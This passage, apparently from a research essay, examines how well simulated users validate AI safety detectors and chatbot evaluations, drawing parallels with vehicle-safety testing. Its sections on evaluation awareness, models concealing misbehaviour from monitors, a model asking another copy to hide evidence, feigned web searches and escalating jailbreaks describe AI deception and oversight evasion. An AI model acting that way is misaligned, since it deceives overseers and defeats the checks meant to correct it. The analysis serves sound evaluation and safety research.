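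Agreement between raters can't reveal such a gap, because they all read the same simulated conversations. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes this as agreement on a distorted signal, and proposes that a test's validity is at most the product of the validity of its tasks, its simulated users and its judge. If these are 70%, 80% and 75% valid, the whole test is at most 42% valid. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, and it seems too simple. Errors at different stages can also cancel out, as they partly did when simulated customers made some tasks too easy and others too hard, and the score then looks better than the test's validity justifies.

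### How rare the real cases are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Bentley and colleagues put the second group at roughly 1.2 million people. The estimated shares of messages were lower, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent.

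Such conversations are more common on a service meant for people in distress. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a chatbot built for mental-health support. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six.

Measuring recall directly requires finding real cases without relying on the detector under test. Because such cases are rare, clinicians who look for them in a random sample have to read a great deal.

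| Real cases | Share | Number to read for 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ash conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 1% | 10,000 |
| ChatGPT messages with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| ChatGPT messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.01% | 1 million |

Even 100 cases would give only a rough estimate. If the detector caught 85 of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points.

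OpenAI's shares are uncertain for a related reason, since nobody can read all of ChatGPT's messages and an estimate has to rely on some automated detector. With recall $R$, false-alarm rate $F$ and a true share $\pi$ of risky messages, the share that a detector flags is

$$\text{flagged} = \pi R + (1-\pi)F$$

If no users showed signs of psychosis but the detector wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, it would flag 0.01% of messages, the same as OpenAI's estimate. This is an extreme case, and OpenAI may well have corrected for false alarms, but small differences in measurement can change its figures considerably.

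### One detector on synthetic and real conversations

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model produce something it has been trained to refuse. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a detector called GradSafe. It calculates the direction in which training the model to agree to a message would change its parameters, and compares that with the direction for known harmful requests. For a whole conversation, the researchers scored each stretch of user messages and kept the highest score.

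They used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, to measure how well the scores separated attacks from harmless conversations. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Attacks | Harmless conversations | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 537 written by people | 183 written by a language model | 0.98 |
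| 537 written by people | 2,000 real ones from WildChat | 0.76 |
| 149 generated automatically | 2,000 real ones from WildChat | 0.50 |

The first two rows use the same attacks, so the drop comes entirely from the harmless conversations. The AUC understates the practical problem. The detector looked nearly perfect on the synthetic test, but when the researchers applied the alarm threshold they had set on synthetic conversations to real ones, it flagged more than 90% of them. A company that relied on the synthetic test would have greatly underestimated the number of false alarms.

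The synthetic conversations were polite and stuck to subjects such as cooking and travel. Most were also only two turns long, which probably explains part of the drop. A detector that keeps the highest score has more chances to raise a false alarm in a longer conversation. If each harmless message has an independent 10% chance of crossing the threshold, a two-message conversation has a 19% chance of being flagged and a ten-message conversation has a 65% chance. Sheta and colleagues matched the WildChat conversations to the attacks by length but did not do this for the synthetic ones, so we can't separate the effect of length from that of content.

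The last row bears on recall. A language model generated these attacks by starting with innocent requests and escalating gradually, and all 149 succeeded against the target model. Even when the detector read the messages one at a time, it couldn't distinguish them from ordinary chat. These automated attacks were harder to catch than those people wrote, whereas the simulated emergency braking failures were easier to catch than the real ones. The two sets of attacks used different tactics, so the difference between them may have little to do with who wrote them. Still, we can't correct a simulated score by assuming that it is always too high.

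This evidence does not measure recall on people at risk, because the human attacks came from a research collection rather than real misuse, and a person planning suicide is not trying to trick the chatbot. The result is still a strong warning about false alarms, which are easier to test for than missed cases because real harmless conversations are plentiful.

Developers can reduce the danger by training on synthetic conversations and testing on real ones. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) takes this approach with small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Most of its evaluation data came from real sources, including medical and mental-health text. All the evaluation sets differed from the training data much more than a held-out synthetic set did, so a score on the held-out set alone would have been a poor guide to the classifiers' performance.

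### A detector checked on real people

Stamatis and colleagues checked Ash's safeguards on 20,000 real conversations that users had agreed to share for research. Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-harm. The chatbot can recommend a crisis line, and a separate classifier scans the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources.

The researchers ran a language-model judge on every conversation four times. Clinicians read the conversations that the judge flagged and the classifier had not. In the first half of the sample, one flag in four runs was enough for clinician review. This produced so many false alarms that the researchers required three flags for the second half.

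| | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 800 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 456 |
| Missed by the classifier, and confirmed by clinicians | 80 |
| No crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 |

These counts imply that the classifier caught at most 85% of the real cases among the conversations that the judge flagged (456 of 536), which assumes that all 456 of its detections were genuine. If only half were genuine, it caught 74%. The chatbot still recommended a crisis line in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. The other three all involved self-harm without suicidal intent.

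The audit depends on the judge, because clinicians never saw most of the conversations the judge didn't flag. To check the judge, Stamatis and colleagues gave clinicians the 600 random conversations without showing them its verdicts. The judge had flagged all six risky conversations. Its measured recall is therefore 100%, but with only six cases, the true figure could be as low as 54%.

The researchers also report that the whole system failed in none of the 600 conversations, so its failure rate is probably below 0.5%. This offers limited reassurance because only about 1% of the conversations involved any risk. A system that failed in 0.5% of conversations would miss about half of the risky ones.

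One user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for suicidal thoughts or a self-harm scar, and colours stood for the level of danger. When the user later wrote only in code, the classifier did not flag the messages, although the chatbot recognised their meaning and offered crisis resources. Someone writing profiles for simulated users would probably not think of such a code.

Several of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. People who agree to share their conversations may also differ from those who don't. The study included four published safety benchmarks, but these mostly used fixed questions and tested the chatbot without its classifier. The results therefore can't show whether a simulated test would have predicted the classifier's 80 misses.

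### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a method that avoids simulating most of the user. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Other models graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on real traffic and compared the rates of misbehaviour. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

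The replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where a misbehaviour's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in only 7 of those cases. Most forecast rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and only a small part to changes in what users wrote. A forecast based on real users' messages can therefore still be badly wrong if the rest of the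 simulation differs from the live system.

For GPT-5.4, the replay also did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, which is a hard baseline to beat when most rates barely change. But the replay was more accurate than this baseline in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially.

This is the best check so far of a simulated test against real use, but it validates only the forecast, because the same graders measured both the predicted and the actual rates. If a grader misses half of all harmful replies both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both measured rates are half the true rates.

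Replaying also produces only one new reply, so it can't show how a user would react to that reply, although preliminary experiments with more turns brought no meaningful improvement. And it needs private conversations, which OpenAI acknowledges outside evaluators generally can't get. When the researchers replayed WildChat conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Those replays were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better.

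Rare failures may not appear in a replay. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer who has tested 1,000 queries without a failure may still want to know what will happen in 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this with extreme value theory, the method that traffic researchers use to estimate crash risk from near-misses. A language model's replies vary, so a query that usually gets a safe answer may occasionally get a harmful one. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. Even if no reply in a test is harmful, some queries will have had a higher elicitation probability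 than others.

Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. The method assumes that for large $n$

$$-\log\left(-\log Q(n)\right) = c + k\log n$$

which is a straight line when plotted against $\log n$. The researchers fit the constants $c$ and $k$ to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the line. Put more simply, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\log Q$ by the same proportion. In this invented example, it shrinks by a quarter each time.

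| One query in | $-\log Q$ | Elicitation probability above | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2% | forecast |

The worst query in the test of 1,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about once in 1,000 attempts. The worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to do so about once in 50 attempts.

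Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, and on choices that would give an AI system more power or keep it running. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous substances were within a factor of ten of the true value. This margin is wide, since the true value for a forecast of 2% could be anywhere from 0.2% to 20%, but it is impressive for an event a hundred times rarer than the test could show directly. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries, instead of just the riskiest, did much worse and usually underestimated the danger.

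The forecast's accuracy depends on where the queries come from. For the dangerous substances, a version of Claude wrote all 100,000 queries in response to a standard request. The researchers then used a small sample of these queries to predict what would happen with a larger one. They assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens otherwise. If real attackers write queries of a kind Claude never writes, the forecast can be much too low for those attackers even if it is accurate for Claude's queries.

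Later methods need fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling, the method that the Michigan group used to make rare crashes frequent. It makes harmful answers more likely by altering the model's internal activity. With 500 samples it can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would probably include no harmful answers. But each estimate covers only one query, so a developer would still need to know how often people send that query.

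Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability over many prompts. Their method draws random prompts, keeps the fraction that gave the most extreme responses, generates variations on those and repeats. If it keeps a tenth each time, and after three rounds a fifth of the prompts produce the behaviour, the estimated probability is

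$$0.1^3 \times 0.2 = 0.0002$$

or one in 5,000. They measured how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The software builds its prompts by turning random numbers into strings of word fragments, and nothing requires these to resemble what a user would type. When the researchers changed how it built the prompts, the estimates changed substantially. They are explicit that the results are "not … estimates of deployment prevalence".

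### From a possible failure to a failure rate

To compare how two chatbots treat suicidal users in an experiment with real people, researchers would have to assign people in crisis to a chatbot that might make things worse. Simulation avoids this risk and allows controls that real conversations rarely offer. Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated their test with mentally healthy simulated users who wanted the same six things, and the chatbots behaved significantly better. This is good evidence that the simulated illness contributed to the failures.

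Simulated users can also reach cases that are missing from old conversations. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a new model may have abilities that earlier conversations never drew on, and that replaying those conversations would then miss the resulting failures. A developer can write a simulated user that tries those abilities before real users do.

A single simulated conversation can show that a failure is possible, as long as a real person could plausibly have written the user's side, which anyone can check by reading it. A single conversation can also show that a detector misses a failure. A developer who learns about the user with the secret code can generate a thousand other codes and see which ones the classifier misses, without knowing how many people use them. Finding no failures is much weaker evidence. If none of VERA-MH's 90 conversations had contained a harmful reply,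 the failure rate could still have been as high as about 3%, and that limit would apply only to users like the ten in the profiles.

Ranking two systems requires more. OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations allow a rough check because they compare an updated GPT-5 with its predecessor on both hard test cases and real traffic. The table shows how much the update reduced undesired replies. The test column is calculated from the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards before and after the update.

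| | Hard test cases | Real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 94% | about 80% |

The test ranked the two versions correctly in all three areas but exaggerated the improvement in mental health and emotional reliance, two areas whose tests were new. OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so the older model was bound to score poorly, which may explain the exaggeration. Adversarial simulated users can cause the same distortion if a developer refines them against one model and then uses them to compare it with another.

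Three correct rankings are also too few to rely on, especially as Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's troublesome prompts predicted the direction of change in only 7 of 13 cases. In SIM-VAIL, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for worrying behaviour, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, but Claude models had played the users and judged the replies. When the researchers used GPT-5 for both jobs, Claude's score rose to 1.9. This was still below the second-lowest score, GPT-5's 3.02, so they concluded that favouritism did not explain Claude's lead. They are probably right, but the 3.02 comes from the original test, and the comparison would be more convincing if GPT-5 had also tested the other chatbots.

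All of this evidence concerns chatbots. A ranking of two detectors can reverse when the mix of failures changes, as it did for the two hypothetical emergency brakes. A simulated test can't show how common each type of failure is among real users. The ranking is more reliable if one detector has higher recall on every type of failure, the simulated cases are realistic, and no type is missing.

Estimating absolute recall requires both the right mix of cases and realistic cases of each type, and running more simulations provides neither. Suppose a classifier caught 85% of 10,000 simulated users at risk. The margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points either way, far narrower than the 54% to 100% range that Stamatis and colleagues got from six real cases. But that margin would apply only to simulated users, and recall on real people could lie well outside it.

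## Where does the comparison between drivers and AI users fail?

Simulated people play two roles in these tests. When engineers test a distraction monitor, the simulated driver fails and the monitor has to detect it. When they test an automated vehicle, the simulated drivers only create a difficult situation, and the vehicle fails if it handles the situation badly. Simulated users usually play the second role. For example, one built-in scenario in Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version of the Petri auditing tool, features a user in a manic episode, and the chatbot fails if it tells that user what they want to hear.

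| System under test | What the simulated person does | What the test should reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction monitor | looks away for too long | whether the monitor notices |
| Automated vehicle | cuts in front of the vehicle | whether the vehicle avoids a crash |
| Chatbot | describes a delusion | whether the chatbot encourages it |
| Crisis classifier | hints at suicidal thoughts | whether the classifier flags the user |

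When a chatbot fails a test with a simulated user, the failure is real, because the real model wrote the harmful reply and only the user's messages were simulated. A crisis classifier, however, has to recognise the simulated messages themselves, so unnatural wording can make its task easier or harder. For example, a simulated user who states a suicide plan outright reasonably tests a chatbot's crisis response but is too easy a case for the classifier.

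### Disagreement about what counts as a failure

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* defines a crash as any overlap between the rectangles that represent two vehicles. Anyone who applies this rule to the same positions will count the same crashes, but there is no such rule for deciding whether an AI's reply encouraged a delusion.

Driving failures can require judgement to identify, as in the 100-Car study, where trained reviewers had to decide what counted as a near-crash. A program can detect some AI failures, such as a customer-service agent cancelling the wrong order. But the AI failures that worry people most tend to require judgement.

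Caban measured how much less raters agree when a question requires judgment. Four raters, Caban and three language models, answered questions about 55 papers on evaluating AI. Their agreement was 0.83 on which agreement statistic a paper reported, which can be looked up, but 0.54 on whether that statistic suited the study, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Whether a reply harmed someone is more like the second question. Caban also found that 26 of the 55 papers reported no agreement statistic that corrects for chance, although the sample was chosen to include various kinds of bad practice and may exaggerate the problem.

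There is not even an agreed standard for judging whether a simulated user is realistic. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the suicide-risk test of that name, points out that the clinicians who rate simulated users may be most familiar with therapy sessions, whereas people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A clinician could therefore mark down a simulated user for being as direct as real users are.

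Labelling errors can push a detector's measured recall in either direction. Take 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are truly harmful (the figures are invented).

| | Labels include 45 harmless cases | Labels omit 20 subtle cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases labelled harmful | 145 | 80 |
| Of these, caught by the detector | 100 | 76 |
| Measured recall | 69% | 95% |
| True recall | 100% | 76% |

In the first column, a perfect detector looks mediocre because the labels are wrong. In the second, the detector misses the same 20 subtle cases as the labellers, so those misses don't lower its score. The second error is more dangerous, and it is quite likely when one language model labels the conversations and a similar one is the detector.

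### Physics limits drivers but not users

The Michigan roundabout simulator moves cars in time steps of 0.4 s. A car travelling at 15 m/s covers 6 m in that time at constant speed. If it can brake at up to 10 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s², it must travel between 5.2 and 6.2 m. Engineers can reject any simulated move outside that range as wrong without looking at recordings. The researchers trained the simulator's safety network on physics and driving rules, which apply in emergencies as much as in ordinary traffic.

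Nothing similar limits what a user can type next. Some of the simulated customers that Zhou and colleagues tested began by introducing themselves as the customer-service agent. That mistake is easy to spot, but a simulated user who is slightly too frank about their symptoms breaks no rule that a program could check. Researchers can find such errors only by comparing simulated users with real ones, and they have few real examples of rare behaviour.

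Crashes also have a natural physical scale, time-to-collision, which reaches zero at impact, so researchers at least know what they are extrapolating towards. Conversations have no equivalent measure of how close a user is to an unusual kind of crisis. The elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues used is a partial substitute, but researchers can't use it to find a kind of query that nobody has thought of. Simulated users are therefore more likely than simulated drivers to leave out whole types of failure, which is likely to make a detector's measured recall too high.

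In one respect, text makes chatbot users easier to simulate than drivers. To test a camera that watches for drowsy drivers, engineers would have to simulate a convincing face. A chatbot receives text in a test, just as it does in use. This advantage shrinks when the AI system can browse the web or edit files, because the test then has to simulate the websites and files too.

### Who counts the failures?

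Police and insurers give researchers a crash count that doesn't come from the simulator or the company whose car is being tested, though it leaves out many minor crashes. The equivalent evidence about AI is in users' private conversations. Developers have good reasons not to publish these, so outsiders mostly depend on what developers report.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both laws mainly address catastrophic risks, so they generally wouldn't cover a chatbot's poor reply to one suicidal user.

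OpenAI has also published individual cases in which its AI agents misbehaved. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026) reports 19 by mid-October 2026, most of them from May or June. Unlike a crash database, this list has no equivalent of miles driven. Without the number of tasks the agents performed, we can't tell whether the rate is closer to 19 in a million or 19 in a billion. The concentration in May and June could mean that the agents behaved worse then, or that OpenAI searched those months more thoroughly. The cases also concern misbehaving agents rather than users, so they offer little help in testing a classifier for users at risk.

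A more basic problem is that people can report only the incidents they notice. If a model causes 40 incidents and monitoring catches half, the developer can report 20. If the next model also causes 40 but hides them better, so that monitoring catches a quarter, reports fall to 10 and the model looks twice as safe. OpenAI's monitoring of GPT-5.6 Sol found attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. In its assessment of the model, the independent evaluator METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. A fall in fatal crashes doesn't raise this suspicion, because fatal crashes are hard to hide from the police.

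Incident reports are still useful as case studies. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as low instead of very low, because recent incident disclosures had made it less certain. Researchers can also build tests from a detailed report, much as Bärgman and colleagues replayed real crashes with a safety system added. For that purpose, a few well-documented incidents are more useful than a long list of one-line summaries. But incident reports can't show how often such incidents happen, and a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says of the company's own tests that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

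### Models that recognise a test

An emergency brake responds to a closing gap in the same way on a test track and on a motorway, but a language model may detect that its user is simulated and then behave differently. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness".

Current models are good at telling tests from real use when asked directly. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own conversations and tasks came from tests or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Much of this seemed to come from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions, and many of the tests involved no simulated user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a similar task with 746 records. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is no better than guessing,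 and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

Simulated users and their surroundings are also easy to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) paired coding sessions simulated by Petri with real ones and asked a model to pick the real one. The model picked the simulated session 4.6% of the time, whereas a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. The rate rose to 32.8% after the researchers gave the auditor model real instructions, tools and code to work with. The same materials hardly helped in a scenario where the model under test could prevent its own shutdown, because the situation itself looked like a test.

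Recognizing a test distorts the result only if the model behaves differently because of it. Suppose a model gives harmful replies in 2% of the conversations it classifies as real and 0.2% of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of simulated conversations and 5% of real ones as tests, the measured failure rate will be 0.22% and the real one 1.9%, nearly nine times as high. A test could also overstate the failure rate. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* describes models that try harder to pass when they detect a test, but also the possibility that they comply more readily with harmful requests because nothing seems to be at stake.

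The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. When Kissane and colleagues made their sessions more realistic, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on impossible coding tasks did not change significantly. They caution that other models and tasks might give different results. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests. This shows that the problem is possible, but not that it is common. The question is hard to settle from what a model says, because it might recognise a test without saying so. At least one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to have recognised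 the test.

Models also misclassify real conversations as tests. When Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare real conversations with each other, it tended to rate the harmful ones least realistic. If a chatbot classifies any description of a crisis as a likely test, it may treat simulated and real people in crisis alike, and the test would be more accurate than its artificial appearance suggests. But the real person would still be worse off if the chatbot took the crisis less seriously as a result.

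Emissions testing offers a parallel to AI models that can recognise tests. In 2015, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code. A language model, however, can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and no particular line of code would reveal the ability.

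Researchers found the Volkswagen problem by measuring the exhaust while the cars were driven on ordinary roads, where the software did not detect a test. The nearest equivalent for AI is to test models with real conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed these with a new reply from the model, all three of their measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use.

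### When the simulator and the judge make the same mistakes

A single company's models may simulate the user, write the chatbot's replies and judge the result. If those models share a blind spot, the test won't reveal it. Caban notes that multiplying the validity of each stage then overestimates the validity of the whole test, because the errors are not independent.

Driving tests have had a version of this problem. In Yan and colleagues' SUMO runs, the automated vehicle and the traffic around it both used the Intelligent Driver Model, and no accidents occurred. Engineers could compare that result with real traffic, where accidents happen, but the same check is harder for rare AI failures.

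One tempting remedy is to use simulators from several companies and trust the results on which they agree. Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tested this idea on opinion surveys. Six language models from four families answered 60 questions while playing randomly chosen people from 12 countries, and Zerhoudi compared their answers with those of real respondents. The error of each simulated estimate has three parts:

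$$\text{error} = a + p + m$$

Here $a$ is the same for all simulators and countries, $p$ is shared by the simulators but varies between countries, and $m$ is specific to one simulator.

| Part of the error | Share of the variation in errors | Visible as disagreement between simulators? | Cancels when comparing countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | about 37% | no | yes |
| $p$ | 21% | no | no |
| $m$ | 42% | yes | no |

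The simulators therefore shared 58% of the variation in their errors, and comparing them with one another could not reveal this shared error. For example, if all six estimated that about 70% of a country supports a policy when the true figure is 50%, their agreement would look reassuring, and adding a seventh simulator with the same bias would make it look more so.

Part of the shared error cancels in comparisons. If the simulators overstate support by 20 points in both France and Japan, the difference between the two countries will be right. But the average error fell only from 19.9 percentage points for single countries to 16.6 for differences between countries, because the other two parts remained. This gives some support to using simulated users to rank two chatbots rather than to measure a failure rate, but only if the bias is similar for both, which Zerhoudi says needs testing. An unusually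 patient simulated user, for example, would help a chatbot that makes many small mistakes more than one that makes few.

Real data can remove some of the shared error. Zerhoudi measured the bias on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from the estimates for the other five, which reduced their average error from 19.4 to 12.9 points. Developers could similarly measure simulated users' bias on groups for which they have real conversations and use it to correct the results for other groups. It is uncertain whether this would work for conversations, since the study covered only single answers to survey questions. Zhou and colleagues' customer-service results suggest that simulated users also share errors, as most of the general-purpose simulators made the agent look more successful than it was with people.

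### People who adapt and people who attack

The driving simulations mostly assume that people behave as they did when researchers recorded them, but a new product can change that behaviour. Drivers who trust an emergency brake may look away more often, and people may cut in front of automated vehicles more readily once they learn that the vehicles always give way. Some drivers have also tried to defeat a safety system. In 2018, the U.S. road safety regulator told a company to stop selling a weight that clipped onto a Tesla's steering wheel and stopped the car from warning drivers to keep their hands on it. A monitor tested only on simulated drivers who don't try to fool it will have lower recall on drivers who do than it had in the test.

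Adaptation is a greater problem for AI because users can change their wording at almost no cost and see the result immediately. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attempts to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 different wordings will succeed with a probability of

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The true figure could be lower, because similar wordings tend to fail together or because the developer bans the account after a few alarms. It could also be higher, because an attacker learns from each failure. Either way, the detector's recall on single attempts poorly predicts how well it stops a determined person. This problem is rare with emergency brakes, since hardly any driver searches for a kind of crash that the brake will miss.

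Users who aren't attackers also adapt. The Ash user who wrote about suicidal thoughts in a private code was in distress, and someone else might choose vague words to avoid another crisis banner like the one an earlier message triggered. A simulated user with fixed instructions and no memory of earlier conversations would never learn to do this, so a test would miss it even if the simulated user's first messages were perfectly realistic.

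Simulated attackers can also adapt if developers instruct them to keep trying until something works. Predicting which attacks real people will use is harder. The mix of crash types on the roads changes slowly, so last year's records are a reasonable guide to next year's crashes. But a wording that gets past a chatbot's safeguards can spread online within days, so an attack absent from every earlier conversation can become common.

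## What would make a detector test with simulated people trustworthy?

Before running a test, developers can decide how closely the simulated failures must match real ones. They can then check whether the match is close enough, and report how many real failures they used in the check. Vehicle-safety researchers have a procedure for setting and checking this tolerance. Developers can calculate how many real failures the check needs with simple arithmetic, but the number is often discouragingly large.

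### Setting a tolerance in advance

A significance test checks whether the difference between simulated and real data is larger than chance would explain. When real data are scarce, a bad simulator can easily pass, because chance could explain almost any difference. In an equivalence test, by contrast, the simulator passes only if the data show that the difference is smaller than a tolerance set beforehand.

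The two tests can disagree in both directions. Wu, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Equivalence Testing and Its Application in Synthetic Pre-Crash Scenario Validation*, compared 866 German injury crashes with the 5,000 synthetic American crashes that the group had generated earlier. Crash severity did not differ significantly between the sets, yet it failed the equivalence test. The leading car's hardest braking did differ significantly, yet it passed. The tolerances were only illustrative, but the procedure is general:

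1. Choose the few measures most likely to affect the detector's performance.
2. Set a tolerance for each measure, and a rule for the overall verdict, before seeing the results.
3. Fit a distribution to each data set by Bayesian methods, which give many plausible versions of each curve instead of one. Calculate the difference for many pairs of versions and find the range that contains the most probable 95% of the results.
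4. Accept the measure only if that whole range lies within the tolerance.

Scarce data make the range wider, so a simulator can't pass just because the testers have few real failures.

### The emergency-braking case

Some differences matter more than others. If an emergency brake prevents every mild crash, the exact share of mild crashes hardly affects the injuries that remain. Wu, Sander and colleagues, in *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios* (April 2026), therefore divide the reference crashes into equal bins and give each bin a weight $\omega_i$. The weight is proportional to the average injury risk that remains after a simulated brake has acted. If $P_i$ is the share of reference crashes in bin $i$ and $\Delta P_i$ is how far the synthetic share differs from it, the two test statistics are

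$$\theta = \max_i\left(\frac{|\Delta P_i|}{P_i}\,\omega_i\right), \qquad \Theta = \sum_i |\Delta P_i|\,\omega_i$$

The first is the largest deviation in any one bin, relative to the bin's size, and the second is the total deviation. The researchers illustrate the calculation with five bins.

| Bin | Reference share | Synthetic share | Weight | Relative deviation × weight | Absolute deviation × weight |
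|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 20% | 16% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 20% | 18% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 20% | 26% | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.048 |

Here $\theta$ is 0.24 and $\Theta$ is 0.11. The first bin is off by only two percentage points, but its high weight makes it count for almost as much as the last bin, which is off by six.

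For the case study, the researchers drew 200 rear-end crashes from their 5,000 synthetic ones as the reference. A simulated emergency brake prevented 159 of them, and the remaining 41 determined the weights. For a bin with a remaining injury risk of 2%, they allowed a relative deviation of 10% and an absolute deviation of five percentage points, which set the limits at 0.10 for $\theta$ and 0.05 for $\Theta$.

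They then tested three sets of crashes against the reference: the 866 German injury crashes, the same crashes reweighted to include more mild ones, and 7,888 crashes by a simulated driver from BMW's Stochastic Cognitive Model. The table shows the range for $\theta$, which had to stay below 0.10.

| Measure | German crashes | German, reweighted | Simulated driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury risk | 0.48–0.58 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.26–0.41 |
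| Leading car's hardest braking | 0.02–0.05 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.22–0.30 |
| Following car's hardest braking | 0.07–0.17 | 0.02–0.09 | 0.21–0.34 |
| Time from the last chance to brake until impact | 0.30–0.39 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.04–0.20 |

Only the reweighted German crashes passed on every measure. The limit on $\Theta$ did not change any of the verdicts.

That pass is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the weights to match the reference on injury risk, which almost guaranteed a pass on that measure. The other three measures are more informative, but the reference comes from a model rather than from real crashes. That model was built partly on the same German database, so the two sets could share errors.

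The simulated driver's failure is also hard to interpret. The researchers put it into each of the 5,000 crash situations 2,000 times, and it never crashed in 4,349 of those situations. Zero crashes in 2,000 runs is compatible with a crash probability of up to about 0.15%, nearly twice the average of 0.08% across all the runs. So many of the missing crashes might have appeared with more runs, and Wu and colleagues say they can't tell whether the model or the limited number of runs explains their absence.

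In a separate check, they ran the test on 1,000 data sets that were equivalent to the reference, and each statistic stayed within its limit in at least 87% of them. A tester would also want to know how often the procedure accepts a bad simulator, and measuring that would take trials with deliberately distorted crashes.

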